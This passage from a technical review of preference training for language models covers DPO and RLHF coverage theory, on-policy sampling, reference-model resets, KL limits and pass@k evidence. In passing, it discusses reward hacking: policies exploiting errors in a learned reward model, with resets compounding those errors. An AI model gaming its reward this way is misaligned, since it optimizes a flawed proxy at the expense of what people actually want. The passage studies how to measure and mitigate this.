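Song and colleagues give a counterexample that shows what goes wrong without global coverage. The reference gives answers A and B a probability of 50% each and C none, so the dataset never contains C. A policy that gives A and B 45% each and C 10% keeps the same margin between A and B, so its DPO loss is the same as the reference's. At β = 0.1, the policy's implied rewards for A and B are off by only about 0.01. But its KL divergence from the reference is infinite, because it can produce an answer that the reference never would. Song and colleagues prove that whenever global coverage fails, some policy can satisfy DPO's accuracy condition in this way and still score infinitely badly on the RLHF objective.

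RLHF avoids this because it computes the KL penalty on answers the policy generates. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the optimal policy's average reward can exceed the reference's by at most 2R. Its KL penalty cannot exceed that gain, so its KL divergence is at most 2R/β, or 20 nats with R = 1 and β = 0.1. RLHF therefore needs only local coverage, meaning a bound on the ratio for policies within that KL divergence of the reference. Under both methods, the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to the coverage constant times the square root of the average squared reward error. RLHF's constant is never larger than DPO's and may be far smaller.

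The result shows that the guarantees differ, not that DPO training will find such a bad policy. A real language model gives every answer some probability, so the divergence is finite. The local constant can also be enormous, and Song and colleagues have to assume it is reasonably small.

They propose a compromise called Hybrid Preference Optimization. It trains on the fixed pairs with DPO's loss and adds an explicit KL penalty, estimated from answers that the policy generates and that need no labels. On Reddit summaries, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate rose from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5%, while its KL divergence fell from 69 to 49 nats. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.4% to 30.7%.

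These gains come from controlling drift. The added penalty pulls the policy towards the reference, so it can only shrink any correction to a misranked pair.

### How repeated sampling speeds up learning

Song and colleagues treat coverage as fixed. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study how it changes when DPO collects new pairs in each round. They assume a simple form of model,

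π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(θ·φ(x, y)),

where φ lists an answer's features and θ their weights. The reference has θ = 0, and the RLHF optimum lies at an unknown θ* at most a distance R away.

Here coverage compares how much the features vary among two policies' answers. Suppose the features vary C times as much in some direction among the optimum's answers as among the sampled ones. If C is large, comparisons between the sampled answers carry little information about that direction. Let C(r) be the largest value of C for any sampling policy within a distance r of the optimum. C(r) can be as large as e^(2r), so a policy closer to the optimum produces more informative pairs.

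Kim and colleagues prove that any offline learner with only n pairs sampled from the reference has a worst-case error at least of order √(C(R)/n). Reducing this error to ε therefore takes about C(R)/ε² pairs.

On-policy DPO improves on this because each round starts closer to the optimum. If a policy at distance r generates n pairs, the next policy's distance is at most about √(k·C(r)/n), where k collects the remaining factors. Suppose C(r) = e^(2r), R = 5, and each batch is large enough to reduce the distance from 5 to 2 in the first round. The formula then gives 0.10 after the second round and 0.015 after the third. If every batch were sampled from the reference instead, the distance would shrink only with the square root of the number of pairs, and reaching 0.015 would take about 18,000 batches under the same formula.

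In the general theorem, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. The total number of pairs is of order C(R)·log(R/ε) or R²/ε², whichever is larger. But the first batch must contain at least about C(R) pairs. If the reference almost never generates answers that reveal the raters' preferences, on-policy training starts as slowly as offline training. The constants are also large, with one factor in the bound about 2,800 when β = 1/R. Kim and colleagues assume that labels follow the raters' true preferences.

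In *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion without assuming this form of model. They prove that a policy's coverage of the optimum must improve as its score on the KL-anchored objective approaches its maximum. Their bound contains a factor of about e^(2R/β), where R is now the largest reward. This factor is about 485 million for R = 1 and β = 0.1, so the bound is more informative about the direction of the effect than its size.

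Kim and colleagues also propose a sampler that needs only two rounds. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, computed in advance to make the comparisons informative about every feature. This distribution comes from G-optimal design, a statistical method that chooses measurements to minimize the largest uncertainty in any prediction. With d features, the sampler needs about dR²/ε² pairs per round, which no longer depends on the reference's coverage. However, the design must be computed separately for every prompt and requires a known list of features. Kim and colleagues did not test this sampler in their language model experiments.

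They do test ordinary on-policy DPO. On Reddit summaries, a Pythia model kept improving over five rounds, while an offline model that made five passes over the first round's pairs levelled off early and then got worse. With Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 changed as follows:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.3% |
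| On-policy DPO, one round | 39.8% |
| On-policy DPO, two rounds | 43.2% |
| On-policy DPO, three rounds | 45.4% |

The advantage over offline DPO is about four points, far from an exponential difference, and the on-policy model received new labels in every round.

### When on-policy data does not help

On-policy pairs are only as good as the answers the policy can write. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice …?* (2025), Sun, Li and colleagues trained three models for one round on either UltraFeedback's answers or the models' own, with the same reward model labelling both:

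| Model | Before training | Fixed answers | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr 7B, fine-tuned | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

The figures are again length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Llama gained more from training on its own answers, Zephyr gained more from the fixed ones, and Phi-2 got worse when it trained on its own answers. The better source of answers also changed as a model improved. After one round on the fixed answers, Zephyr reached 33.3% with a second round on its own answers, but only 23.8% with a second round on the fixed ones.

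Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A weak model first needs varied answers that show it what raters like, and a stronger one then benefits from high-quality answers close to what it already writes. They identify a model's stage by having the reward model compare its answers with the dataset's, and they recommend on-policy data if the model's answers win more than half the time. Before training, Llama's answers won 62% of comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%, which matches the results in the table. The test failed once, on a Zephyr model that had already trained on its own answers. Its answers won 58% of comparisons, but it still gained more from training on the dataset's answers.

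Pan and colleagues also found that mixing on-policy rejected answers into 10% of the data helped more when the preferred answers were good. The win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with good preferred answers and from 25.8% to 27.7% with poor ones. On-policy sampling can also do serious damage when the loss has no reference model. Sun and colleagues' Llama model, trained with SLiC-HF, reached 28.9% after a round on fixed answers, then fell to 12.7% after a round on its own answers.

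### The same optimum, reached sooner

Kim and colleagues' algorithm samples from the current policy but keeps the original reference in the loss, so its target is the ordinary RLHF optimum. Their theorem gives the rate at which the policy approaches that optimum. On-policy DPO can reach it with fewer comparisons, but even with perfect convergence, the pair in the worked example ends at −9.

Collecting new votes may even help the misranking persist. Prolonged offline training on a single recorded vote would eventually reverse the worked pair's ranking. If raters instead vote again each time the two answers appear, one vote in four goes the other way and, as with soft labels, training no longer pushes the model to reverse the ranking. Training does push toward a reversal if a reward model labels the pairs and always picks the higher-scoring answer, because it labels the pair the same way every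 time.

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, also sample new answers in each round but keep the original model as the reference. Kim and colleagues recommend the same, because using the previous round's policy as the reference would compound the rewards until the policy gave only the highest-scoring answer.

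## The case for a better or updated reference

Some researchers keep the DPO or RLHF objective, including its KL penalty, and change only the model that serves as π_ref. They either choose a stronger reference at the start or update it as the policy improves. This is appealing because the ideal policy's margin on a pair is δ(π*) = δ(π_ref) + Δr/β, so each nat that a new reference adds to δ(π_ref) also adds a nat to δ(π*).

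### Stronger fixed references

Ordinary DPO uses a copy of the starting policy as its reference, so every pair begins with a gradient weight of 1/2. With a separate reference, the initial weight becomes σ(β(δ(π_ref) − δ(π_start))), where π_start is the policy before training. The table applies this formula to the worked pair for four possible references, with β = 0.1, 75% agreement and a policy that starts at −20.

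| Reference's margin (nats) | Optimal margin (nats) | Initial DPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| −60 | −49 | 0.02 |
| −20 (copy of the policy) | −9 | 0.50 |
| −9 | +2 | 0.75 |
| +20 | +31 | 0.98 |

A reference that ranks the pair correctly moves the optimum to +31 and almost doubles the initial weight. A reference at −60 makes both worse. Its optimum of −49 is below the policy's own starting margin, so training on the raters' true split would make the preferred answer relatively less likely. Training on a single recorded verdict would still raise the margin, but with less than a twentieth of the usual weight. Cha and Cho's claim that initial gradients are weak is correct in this case, though not in ordinary DPO.

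A stronger reference therefore helps when its margins on the training pairs are better than the policy's, which better general performance does not guarantee. A capable model may give the dataset's preferred answers a low probability because it would have phrased them differently. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that a stronger reference improved DPO only when it was similar to the model in training. But a similar model is also likely to make similar ranking errors. Yuan and colleagues see a practical limit to using better references, since even their SimPO-trained reference misranked about 45% of pairs.

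*Pre-DPO* (2025) trains a better reference that still resembles the policy. Developers first run ordinary preference training, then use the resulting model as the reference for a second DPO run that starts from the original model. A pair starts the second run with a weight above 1/2 if the first run raised its margin and below 1/2 if the first run lowered it. On the worked pair, an ideal first run ends at a margin of −9, so the second run starts with a weight of 0.75 and has a target margin of +2.

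In the second run, the same rule would give less weight and a lower target to pairs that moved the wrong way, such as the HH-RLHF conversation about bath toys. Like Selective DPO, this approach favors pairs the model has already shown it can learn.

### Aligning before distilling

Developers often distil a small model from a larger one, training it to imitate the larger model's output. They then use the distilled model as both the starting policy and the reference. Cha and Cho argue that preference training should come before distillation, because distillation keeps common kinds of answer and drops rare ones. The distilled model seldom generates a rare answer that raters would prefer, so that answer seldom appears in on-policy data. When it does appear, the KL penalty limits how much training raises its probability.

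They describe this penalty as growing without limit as the reference's probability approaches zero. For real probabilities it is finite but can still be decisive. Raising an answer's probability from 2 in a billion to one half incurs a penalty of about 1.9 units of reward at β = 0.1. A reward model with scores between −1 and 1 could barely offset that, because its scores can differ by at most 2.

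In a toy experiment, Cha and Cho used a true distribution with eight clusters of points, a model that covered six of them and a distilled model that covered three or four. They trained the models toward one target cluster with DPO and two reinforcement learning algorithms, repeating each setting 20 times. Preference training before distillation gave higher rewards and more consistent results than distilling first. Training the distilled models for longer did not close the gap.

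Cha and Cho then compared two pipelines using language models from the SmolLM2 family. One trained a 360-million-parameter model on preferences and then distilled it to 135 million parameters. The other distilled first and then trained the smaller model on preferences. The final models were the same size, but the one from the first pipeline again earned more reward with both DPO and reinforcement learning. The test does not isolate the effect of rare answers. The larger model had more capacity during preference training, and the reward came from a third model that Cha and Cho had distilled from the larger one, so the larger model was almost certain to cover the target.

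### Moving the reference during training

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, update the reference within a single DPO run. Their method, trust-region DPO (TR-DPO), has two versions. The hard update copies the current policy into the reference after a fixed number of steps, which is a reference reset. The soft update moves the reference's parameters part of the way toward the policy's:

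θ_ref ← α·θ + (1 − α)·θ_ref,

where θ stands for the policy's parameters and α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the move.

Resetting the reference counteracts premature satisfaction. When the worked pair's margin has risen from −20 to −9, the policy still ranks the pair incorrectly, but the gradient weight has fallen to 0.25. Copying the policy into the reference makes their margins equal again, which returns the weight to 0.50. But a reset gives every pair a weight of 0.50, including those the policy already ranks correctly, so it does not concentrate training on the errors.

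Resets also move the optimum. Suppose that each round of training reaches its exact optimum before the next begins. The first round gives

π₁(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β).

The second round treats π₁ as the reference and multiplies by the same factor again:

π₂(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(2r(x, y)/β).

After k rounds the exponent is k·r(x, y)/β, which is what a single round with strength β/k would give. On a pair, the margin becomes

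δ(π_k) = δ(π_ref) + k·Δr/β.

Each round adds about 11 nats to the log-ratio of the worked pair, taking it from −20 to −9 and then to about +2. Two rounds reverse the ranking and leave the preferred answer about seven times as likely as the rejected one. In general, the ranking becomes correct once the number of rounds, k, exceeds βc/Δr, where c is the reference's error. An error of 50 nats takes five rounds at this level of agreement, and the HH-RLHF pair about VPN providers, with its error of 457.6 nats, would take 42.

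The equivalence also limits the case for resets, because a smaller β could reach the same optimum directly. As the rounds accumulate, the effective β approaches zero and even a 51 to 49 split among raters turns into near-certainty, which is the compounding that Kim and colleagues warned against. Any advantage of resets over a lower β would have to come from the path that training takes.

### Resets compared with a lower β

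Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested for such an advantage on Reddit summaries. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for true preferences and trained smaller reward models on its outputs. They trained the policy only on a smaller model's scores, so they could measure its true reward separately. For reinforcement learning they used a form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several answers to a prompt and makes those with above-average reward more likely. The table shows how often the large reward model scored the policy's summary higher than the dataset's.

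| Model | Supervised fine-tuning only | DPO | TR-DPO, hard update | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets raised GRPO's scores by 8 to 16 points on three of the four models and made no real difference on the fourth. TR-DPO scored within two points of DPO throughout, sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

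To compare resets with a lower β, Ackermann and colleagues trained Pythia 1B once with β = 0.06 and a fixed reference, and once with β = 0.3 and a reset every 200 steps. After five resets, the two runs should have had nearly the same optimum. Their scores from the reward model used in training were similar, but the run with resets had a much higher true reward. No fixed β matched that result. Dividing β by the round number while keeping the original reference worked better than a constant β but still did worse than resets, even though the ideal policy in each round was the same for both methods.

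Ackermann and colleagues explain this by where in parameter space each round ends. At the start of a round, the reward climbs quickly and the gradients are large. Once the reward has levelled off, further training brings the policy to a flatter region, where small changes to its parameters reduce the reward only slightly. They measured flatness by perturbing the parameters in 32 random ways and recording the largest loss of reward. As the gradients shrank, the region became flatter and the reward model predicted preferences between the policy's own answers more accurately. The next round then started where the reward was more reliable, and the new anchor kept the policy near that point.

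Flatness should go with accuracy because, if the true reward differs little between two nearly identical answers, a reward model that scores them very differently must be wrong about the difference. Ackermann and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the reward model's extra loss. For example, if the true gap between two such answers is at most 0.5 and the reward model's gap exceeds 2, the pair adds at least 2(σ(2) − σ(0.5))² ≈ 0.13 to the loss. The argument assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which text does not have. It also does not rule out a reward model that is wrong across a wide, flat region.

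The theory would explain TR-DPO's weak results, because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues offer this explanation only as speculation, and the difference might also come from DPO's fixed training pairs.

The advantage of resets did not carry over to a second task. On AlpacaFarm's instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, Qwen models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters reached win rates of 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% with resets, and 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with a fixed reference. Penalizing large gradients directly, without a KL anchor, did better than both, at 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%. If the flatness explanation is right, resets are an indirect and inefficient way to get flatness, which developers can target directly.

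### Coverage collapse under a fixed reference

Resets may also help when the reward is perfectly accurate. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study whether reinforcement learning makes good use of a base model (the model from which training starts) that already produces the best answer fairly often. They measure coverage by the average number of answers a model must generate to get one with the highest possible reward, so a lower number means better coverage.

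They analyse REINFORCE, the algorithm from which GRPO and the widely used proximal policy optimization (PPO) descend. REINFORCE makes each generated answer more likely in proportion to its reward. In their example, a prompt has one best answer with reward 1, a second-best answer with reward 1 − 3ε and many answers with reward 0. The small number ε also sets how close the trained policy must come to the maximum reward. The base model gives the best answer a probability of 1/6 and the second-best 1/3, and spreads the remaining 1/2 over the answers with reward 0. Its coverage is 6, which is good, but it misranks the top two answers by log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

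Each answer has an adjustable score, and the policy's probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these scores. Without a KL penalty, one exact gradient step changes an answer's score in proportion to

π(y)·(r(y) − average reward).

With ε = 0.001, the average reward starts at 0.499, so the best answer's score rises at a rate of 0.084 and the second-best's at 0.166. The second-best rises about twice as fast because the policy generates it twice as often, and its lead widens as it becomes more likely. It gains the probability that the worthless answers lose, and the average reward climbs steadily because the second-best answer is nearly as good as the best.

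Meanwhile the best answer becomes very rare, which Huang and colleagues call coverage collapse. Recovery is slow because the best answer is now only about 3ε better than the policy's average, which makes its update small. The update shrinks further because the policy almost never generates that answer.

A KL penalty does not prevent the collapse. With a fixed reference, the optimal policy also misranks the top two answers unless the correction 3ε/β exceeds 0.69. To end up within ε of the maximum reward and stay there, the policy needs a correction of at least log 4 ≈ 1.39, so β must be at most about 2.2ε. A penalty that weak has almost no effect until the best answer has already become rare.

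The theorem gives explicit bounds on how bad the coverage gets and how many gradient steps the policy needs to reach the required accuracy. These are the values for a learning rate of 0.2, the largest the theorem covers.

| Allowed shortfall ε | Coverage after the collapse | Minimum number of gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 to 37 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 390 to 8,100 | 680 |
| 0.0001 | 10 billion to 216 billion | 57 billion |

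Both bounds grow exponentially in 1/√ε. They hold with exact gradients and a separate score for each answer, so the growth cannot be due to sampling noise or an inflexible model. Without a KL penalty, the minimum number of steps is far larger, about 4 × 10²⁵ for ε = 0.001, so a weak penalty helps somewhat.

In the last row of the table, the ranking error for this pair grows from 0.69 nats to more than 23 nats before training begins to correct it. However, the two answers differ in reward by only 0.0003. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters would prefer the best answer 50.01% of the time, and a policy that always gave the second-best would lose almost no reward. Coverage collapse is harmful only when the second-best answer is clearly worse than the best but still good enough that the policy shifts toward it early in training.

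Huang and colleagues ran a version with a larger gap, in which the second-best answer had a reward of 0.8 and the base model gave the best answer a probability of 1/16. REINFORCE with a fixed reference plateaued for a long time and first reached an average reward of 0.99 after 7,364 steps. Reaching that reward took 2,911 steps with a reset every 100 steps, and 520 with a reset every 10.

In those figures, frequent resets work better, whereas Ackermann and colleagues generally got better results with more steps between resets. The difference in rewards could explain this. The toy problem's reward is exact, so settling into a flat region before moving on has no benefit.

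### How resets preserve coverage

Huang and colleagues' remedy, Approximate Policy Mirror Descent (APMD), resets the reference model every round. Each round trains toward the optimum of the KL-anchored objective with a large β, and the resulting policy becomes the reference for the next round. The anchor can be strong because each round only needs to change the policy a little, and the small improvements add up.

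An exact round multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The highest-reward answers get the largest multiplier, so their share cannot fall, however rare they are. A gradient step differs because it favors answers that are already common. After t exact rounds, the shortfall from the maximum reward is at most β·log(C)/t, where C is the base model's coverage. With C = 6 and β = 1, 180 rounds are enough to bring the shortfall below 0.01.

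Real training only approximates each round, and errors could build up. The central theorem states how much error the method tolerates. If the KL divergence between each learned policy and that round's ideal stays below

1/(64·C·T²·log(eT)),

where T is the number of rounds, then the final shortfall is at most β·log(2C)/T. In addition, on most prompts every policy along the way gives the best answers at least half the probability that the base model gave them.

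In the same example, the theorem requires 249 rounds and sets a strict tolerance: each round must come within about 6 billionths of a nat of its ideal. The coverage guarantee then holds for at least 80% of prompts.

The strong anchor makes such precision possible by keeping the policy close to both the reference and the round's target, so the gradients do not vanish as they do during a collapse. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of gradient steps needed by a simplified PPO with resets grows roughly as 1/ε³, not exponentially. They prove similar guarantees for simplified versions of other algorithms, including the one behind the Kimi models.

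These guarantees rest on strong assumptions. The policy must be softmax linear, meaning that an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features. The reward must be bounded and must be a weighted sum of the same features. But a real language model's features change as it trains. The theory also treats each answer as a single unit, whereas the probability ratios between two policies can become very large over a long sequence of tokens.

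Huang and colleagues add that DPO is prone to the same collapse when it trains on new answers but keeps the original reference, because it has the same optimum as the fixed-reference objective. This does not follow from the theorem, which concerns the path that REINFORCE takes. DPO has a different gradient and could reach the same optimum by a different path.

Several developers already reset the reference. DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL, two 2025 recipes for training reasoning models, do so periodically, and Kimi K1.5 and K2 measure each update from the current policy. ProRL resets the reference because the KL penalty had grown until it dominated the objective and slowed learning. But developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps on each batch of answers, while in theory, each round should be solved closely before the next begins.

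### What the first reference protected

Staying close to the original reference preserves its rankings, but also its fluent writing, knowledge and other abilities that the reward may not measure. After a reset, the penalty only discourages departures from the most recent model. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimum's KL divergence from the original model is at most 20 nats after one round, but this limit rises to 200 after ten rounds if each is solved exactly.

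Resets compound the reward model's mistakes in the same way as its correct judgments. Suppose it overrates a bad answer by one unit relative to an equally bad one. At β = 0.3, each exact round multiplies the odds of the overrated answer against the other by about 28, and six rounds multiply them by about 485 million.

One reply is that a low β gives up the same protection. By the β/k equivalence, k rounds of resets allow no more drift at the optimum than one round at β/k, and the developer can stop after any round. Ackermann and colleagues also found that, on Reddit summaries, resets gave more true reward for a given distance from the initial model.

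Their AlpacaFarm results suggest that this depends on the reward model. They ran the whole procedure three times with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training a new reward model each time. Resets beat the fixed reference by 42.4% to 38.5% in the run with the most accurate reward model, but lost in the other two, by 22.3% to 25.1% and by 27.1% to 27.6%. Three runs are few, but the pattern fits the idea that staying close to the original reference matters most when the reward is unreliable.

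The coverage theorem is a partial answer to the objection, since it limits how far the best answers can fall below their original probability. But this limit applies only to answers with the highest reward. If a good answer scores slightly lower, its probability goes to zero over many exact rounds. The same is true of any skill that the reward does not measure.

Developers can also keep some influence from the initial model while the reference moves. Elastic Reset, a 2023 method that Ackermann and colleagues describe, maintains a running average of the policy's parameters. It periodically replaces the policy with that average and restarts the average from the initial model, which pulls training back toward its starting point. The 2022 recipe behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, protected general abilities in a different way, by mixing in ordinary training on pretraining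 text. A developer could combine this mixing with resets, but neither Ackermann and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tested the combination or measured which abilities a model loses as its reference moves.

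## Whether the reference limits what training can reach

Resetting the reference and lowering β both let a policy move further from its original reference, but neither guarantees that training will find better answers. People often conflate three limits that the reference can impose: which answers it can ever produce, how far the ideal policy can move from it, and how many samples it takes to find a rare good answer. For most language models, the third is the main obstacle, and it remains even without the KL anchor.

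### Answers with zero probability

The ideal policy multiplies the reference's probability for each answer by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales. If the reference gives an answer zero probability, the ideal policy does too, for any finite reward.

This rarely matters for language models because they compute token probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates a score for each token and divides by the total. The exponential of a finite score is never zero, so every sequence of tokens has a nonzero probability. Exact zeros arise mainly when developers truncate sampling. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) truncated sampling to discard the least likely tokens when they tested their models, but not when they trained them.

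For this reason, Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, think that checking whether a behavior has exactly zero probability is the wrong test of what a model can do. They propose "accessible support", meaning the behaviors a model can practically produce with a finite budget for sampling, search and training. In their terms, training elicits an ability if it makes an accessible behavior more likely, and creates one if it makes an inaccessible behavior accessible. They offer no single way to measure accessible support, and what counts as accessible depends on the budget.

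### Distance from the reference

The KL anchor also limits how far the ideal policy π* can move. That policy scores at least as high on the RLHF objective as the reference, which pays no KL penalty, so its own penalty cannot exceed the expected reward it gains. Let Δr now stand for this gain, and not for the reward gap between two answers. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, state the limit as

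KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≤ Δr/β.

At typical values of β, this still lets training move the policy far from the reference. Suppose good answers have a reward of 1 and all others 0, so the gain cannot exceed 1. The table shows the resulting limit, and how rare good answers can be under the reference and still make up half of the ideal policy's output.

| β | Largest possible KL divergence | Rarest good answers that reach 50% |
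|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 nats | 1 in 8 |
| 0.1 | 10 nats | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 nats | 1 in 10^43 |

At β = 0.01, the objective would favor good answers far too rare for anyone to sample.

The distance limit also has little effect on whether a particular pair stays misranked. KL divergence is an average over the answers the policy generates, and the two answers in a pair are usually too improbable to affect it. If the preferred answer has a log-probability of −267 and the other has −247, raising the preferred answer by 20 nats produces a tie and adds only about 10^−106 nats to the divergence. The ideal policy still leaves the pair misranked if the reward from giving the preferred answer slightly more often is even smaller than the penalty for that added divergence.

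Yamamoto and Kawahara use the limit to argue that preference training can change which facts a model retrieves while mostly preserving the facts it stores. They convert KL divergence into total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event. Total variation is at most √(KL/2), but it can never exceed 1, so the conversion is uninformative once the KL divergence reaches 2 nats. With a reward gain of 1, the limit allows 2 nats or more at any β of 0.5 or less. The limit also covers only the ideal policy, and they note that a trained policy can overshoot it when training goes on too long.

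### The cost of finding a rare answer

Best-of-N sampling shows how many samples it takes to find a rare good answer. A developer generates N answers to a prompt and keeps the one that a reward model or a checking program scores highest. If each answer is good with probability p, at least one of the N is good with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is small, a 50% chance of finding a good answer takes about 0.69/p samples, and a 95% chance takes about 3/p.

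| Chance that an answer is good | Samples for a 50% chance of one | Samples for a 95% chance | Groups of 8 with no good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 43% |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 99.2% |
| 1 in a million | 693,000 | 3 million | 99.999% |
| 1 in 485 million | 336 million | 1.5 billion | nearly 100% |

The bottom row has the odds of the worked pair's preferred answer if its two answers were the only possible ones.

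The number of samples best-of-N needs grows at least exponentially with its KL divergence from the sampled model. Best-of-N can return an answer only if it appears among the N draws, so it cannot raise any answer's probability more than N-fold, and its KL divergence is at most log N. Reaching a divergence of 10 nats, which the anchor can permit at β = 0.1, would take at least 22,000 samples per prompt.

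Reinforcement learning requires this computation during training instead of at every use, but it starts from the same samples. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average of its group. With a pass-or-fail reward, a group with only wrong answers gives no gradient, because every reward equals the average. The last column of the table shows how often that happens with groups of eight. Removing the KL term lets the policy respond more strongly to a success but does not make the first success come sooner.

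Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a version of this for training with no KL term. Their analysis uses the base model only as a source of samples. If the base model gives the correct answer with probability α, the number of reward checks needed for training grows in proportion to 1/α. A model that guesses uniformly among k tokens at each of N positions has α = k^(−N), so a 20-token answer with ten options per token would take on the order of 10^20 checks. They also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm with the same access to the base model and the reward can do much better. The theorems assume one correct answer per prompt and a simplified model in which training adjusts only the weights on fixed features.

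Extra information can reduce the number of checks needed. If the reward checks every token as the model writes it, the model has to find only one correct token at a time, so the number of checks grows with N·k instead of k^N. In the same example, N·k is 200 before other factors. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that a model learns nothing from problems it never solves until some outside structure makes the reward informative.

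What a model can learn from examples depends on where they came from. A dataset can also supply answers that the model would never have sampled, and supervised fine-tuning and offline DPO can raise their probability. Li and Liu therefore reject the idea that reinforcement learning discovers while supervised learning only imitates.

### More reliable or more able

Researchers use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, to look for new abilities. If training only makes a model more reliable, its lead over the base model should shrink as k grows. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues found this pattern in reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

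The table shows newer measurements taken before and after reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues used 120 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Shen and colleagues ran the next four comparisons. In the last, from *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions by searching a small collection of documents.

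| Task and model | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in k attempts | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, Qwen3 4B | 10.3% → 19.8% | 61.6% → 61.4% | 256 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3 8B | 23.7% → 34.4% | 77.3% → 68.8% | 64 |
| Coding, Qwen3 1.7B | 32.2% → 63.0% | 84.8% → 70.3% | 64 |
| Knights and Knaves, Qwen 2.5 3B | 6.5% → 93.4% | 76.4% → 98.0% | 64 |
| Cryptarithms, Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.4% → 31.8% | 22.4% → 31.8% | 64 |
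| Two-step search questions, Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.3% → 33.5% | 77% → 81% | 64 |

The mathematics and coding results are the best evidence that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. Qwen3 4B nearly doubled its single-attempt score on AIME but gained nothing when given 256 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar result for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whose success rate rose by 2.1 points with one attempt but fell from 66.7% to 63.3% with 64 attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after training. The untrained model could already solve all of them within 64 attempts. The paper does find a modest improvement in reasoning after longer training.

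Some of the gain is superficial. Zhang and colleagues made the base model begin every AIME answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, and this alone recovered 35% of the improvement in first-attempt accuracy. They also built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the answer, except where the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. At those positions, about 4% of the total, the hybrid used the trained model's choice. It recovered about nine-tenths of the improvement and solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, six points more than the trained model. Training had therefore taught the model useful choices that did not require the accompanying loss of variety. The hybrid's lead over the base model was about as large but could be due to chance.

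The strongest evidence that training can go beyond what the reference model can do comes from Knights and Knaves puzzles. Each puzzle has three to seven people who either always lie or always tell the truth, and the model must work out who is who. After training, the model solved more of them in one attempt than the base model did in 64. The base model's success rate in 64 attempts (pass@64) may even overstate its ability. If every puzzle has one solution, random guessing would solve about 5% of the test set in one attempt and 78% in 64, close to the base model's 6.5% and 76.4%. Its high pass@64 is therefore little evidence that it could already reason through the puzzles. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns more generally that drawing many samples produces accidental successes when a task has few possible answers.

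The cryptarithms, puzzles in which each letter of a sum stands for a digit, are weaker evidence that training expanded what the model can solve. The trained model solved 31.8% of them whether it had one attempt or 64, but the base model would probably overtake it with more attempts. A model with a 0.4% chance of solving each puzzle on each attempt would solve about 23% of them in 64 attempts, almost exactly the base model's score, and 98% in 1,000.

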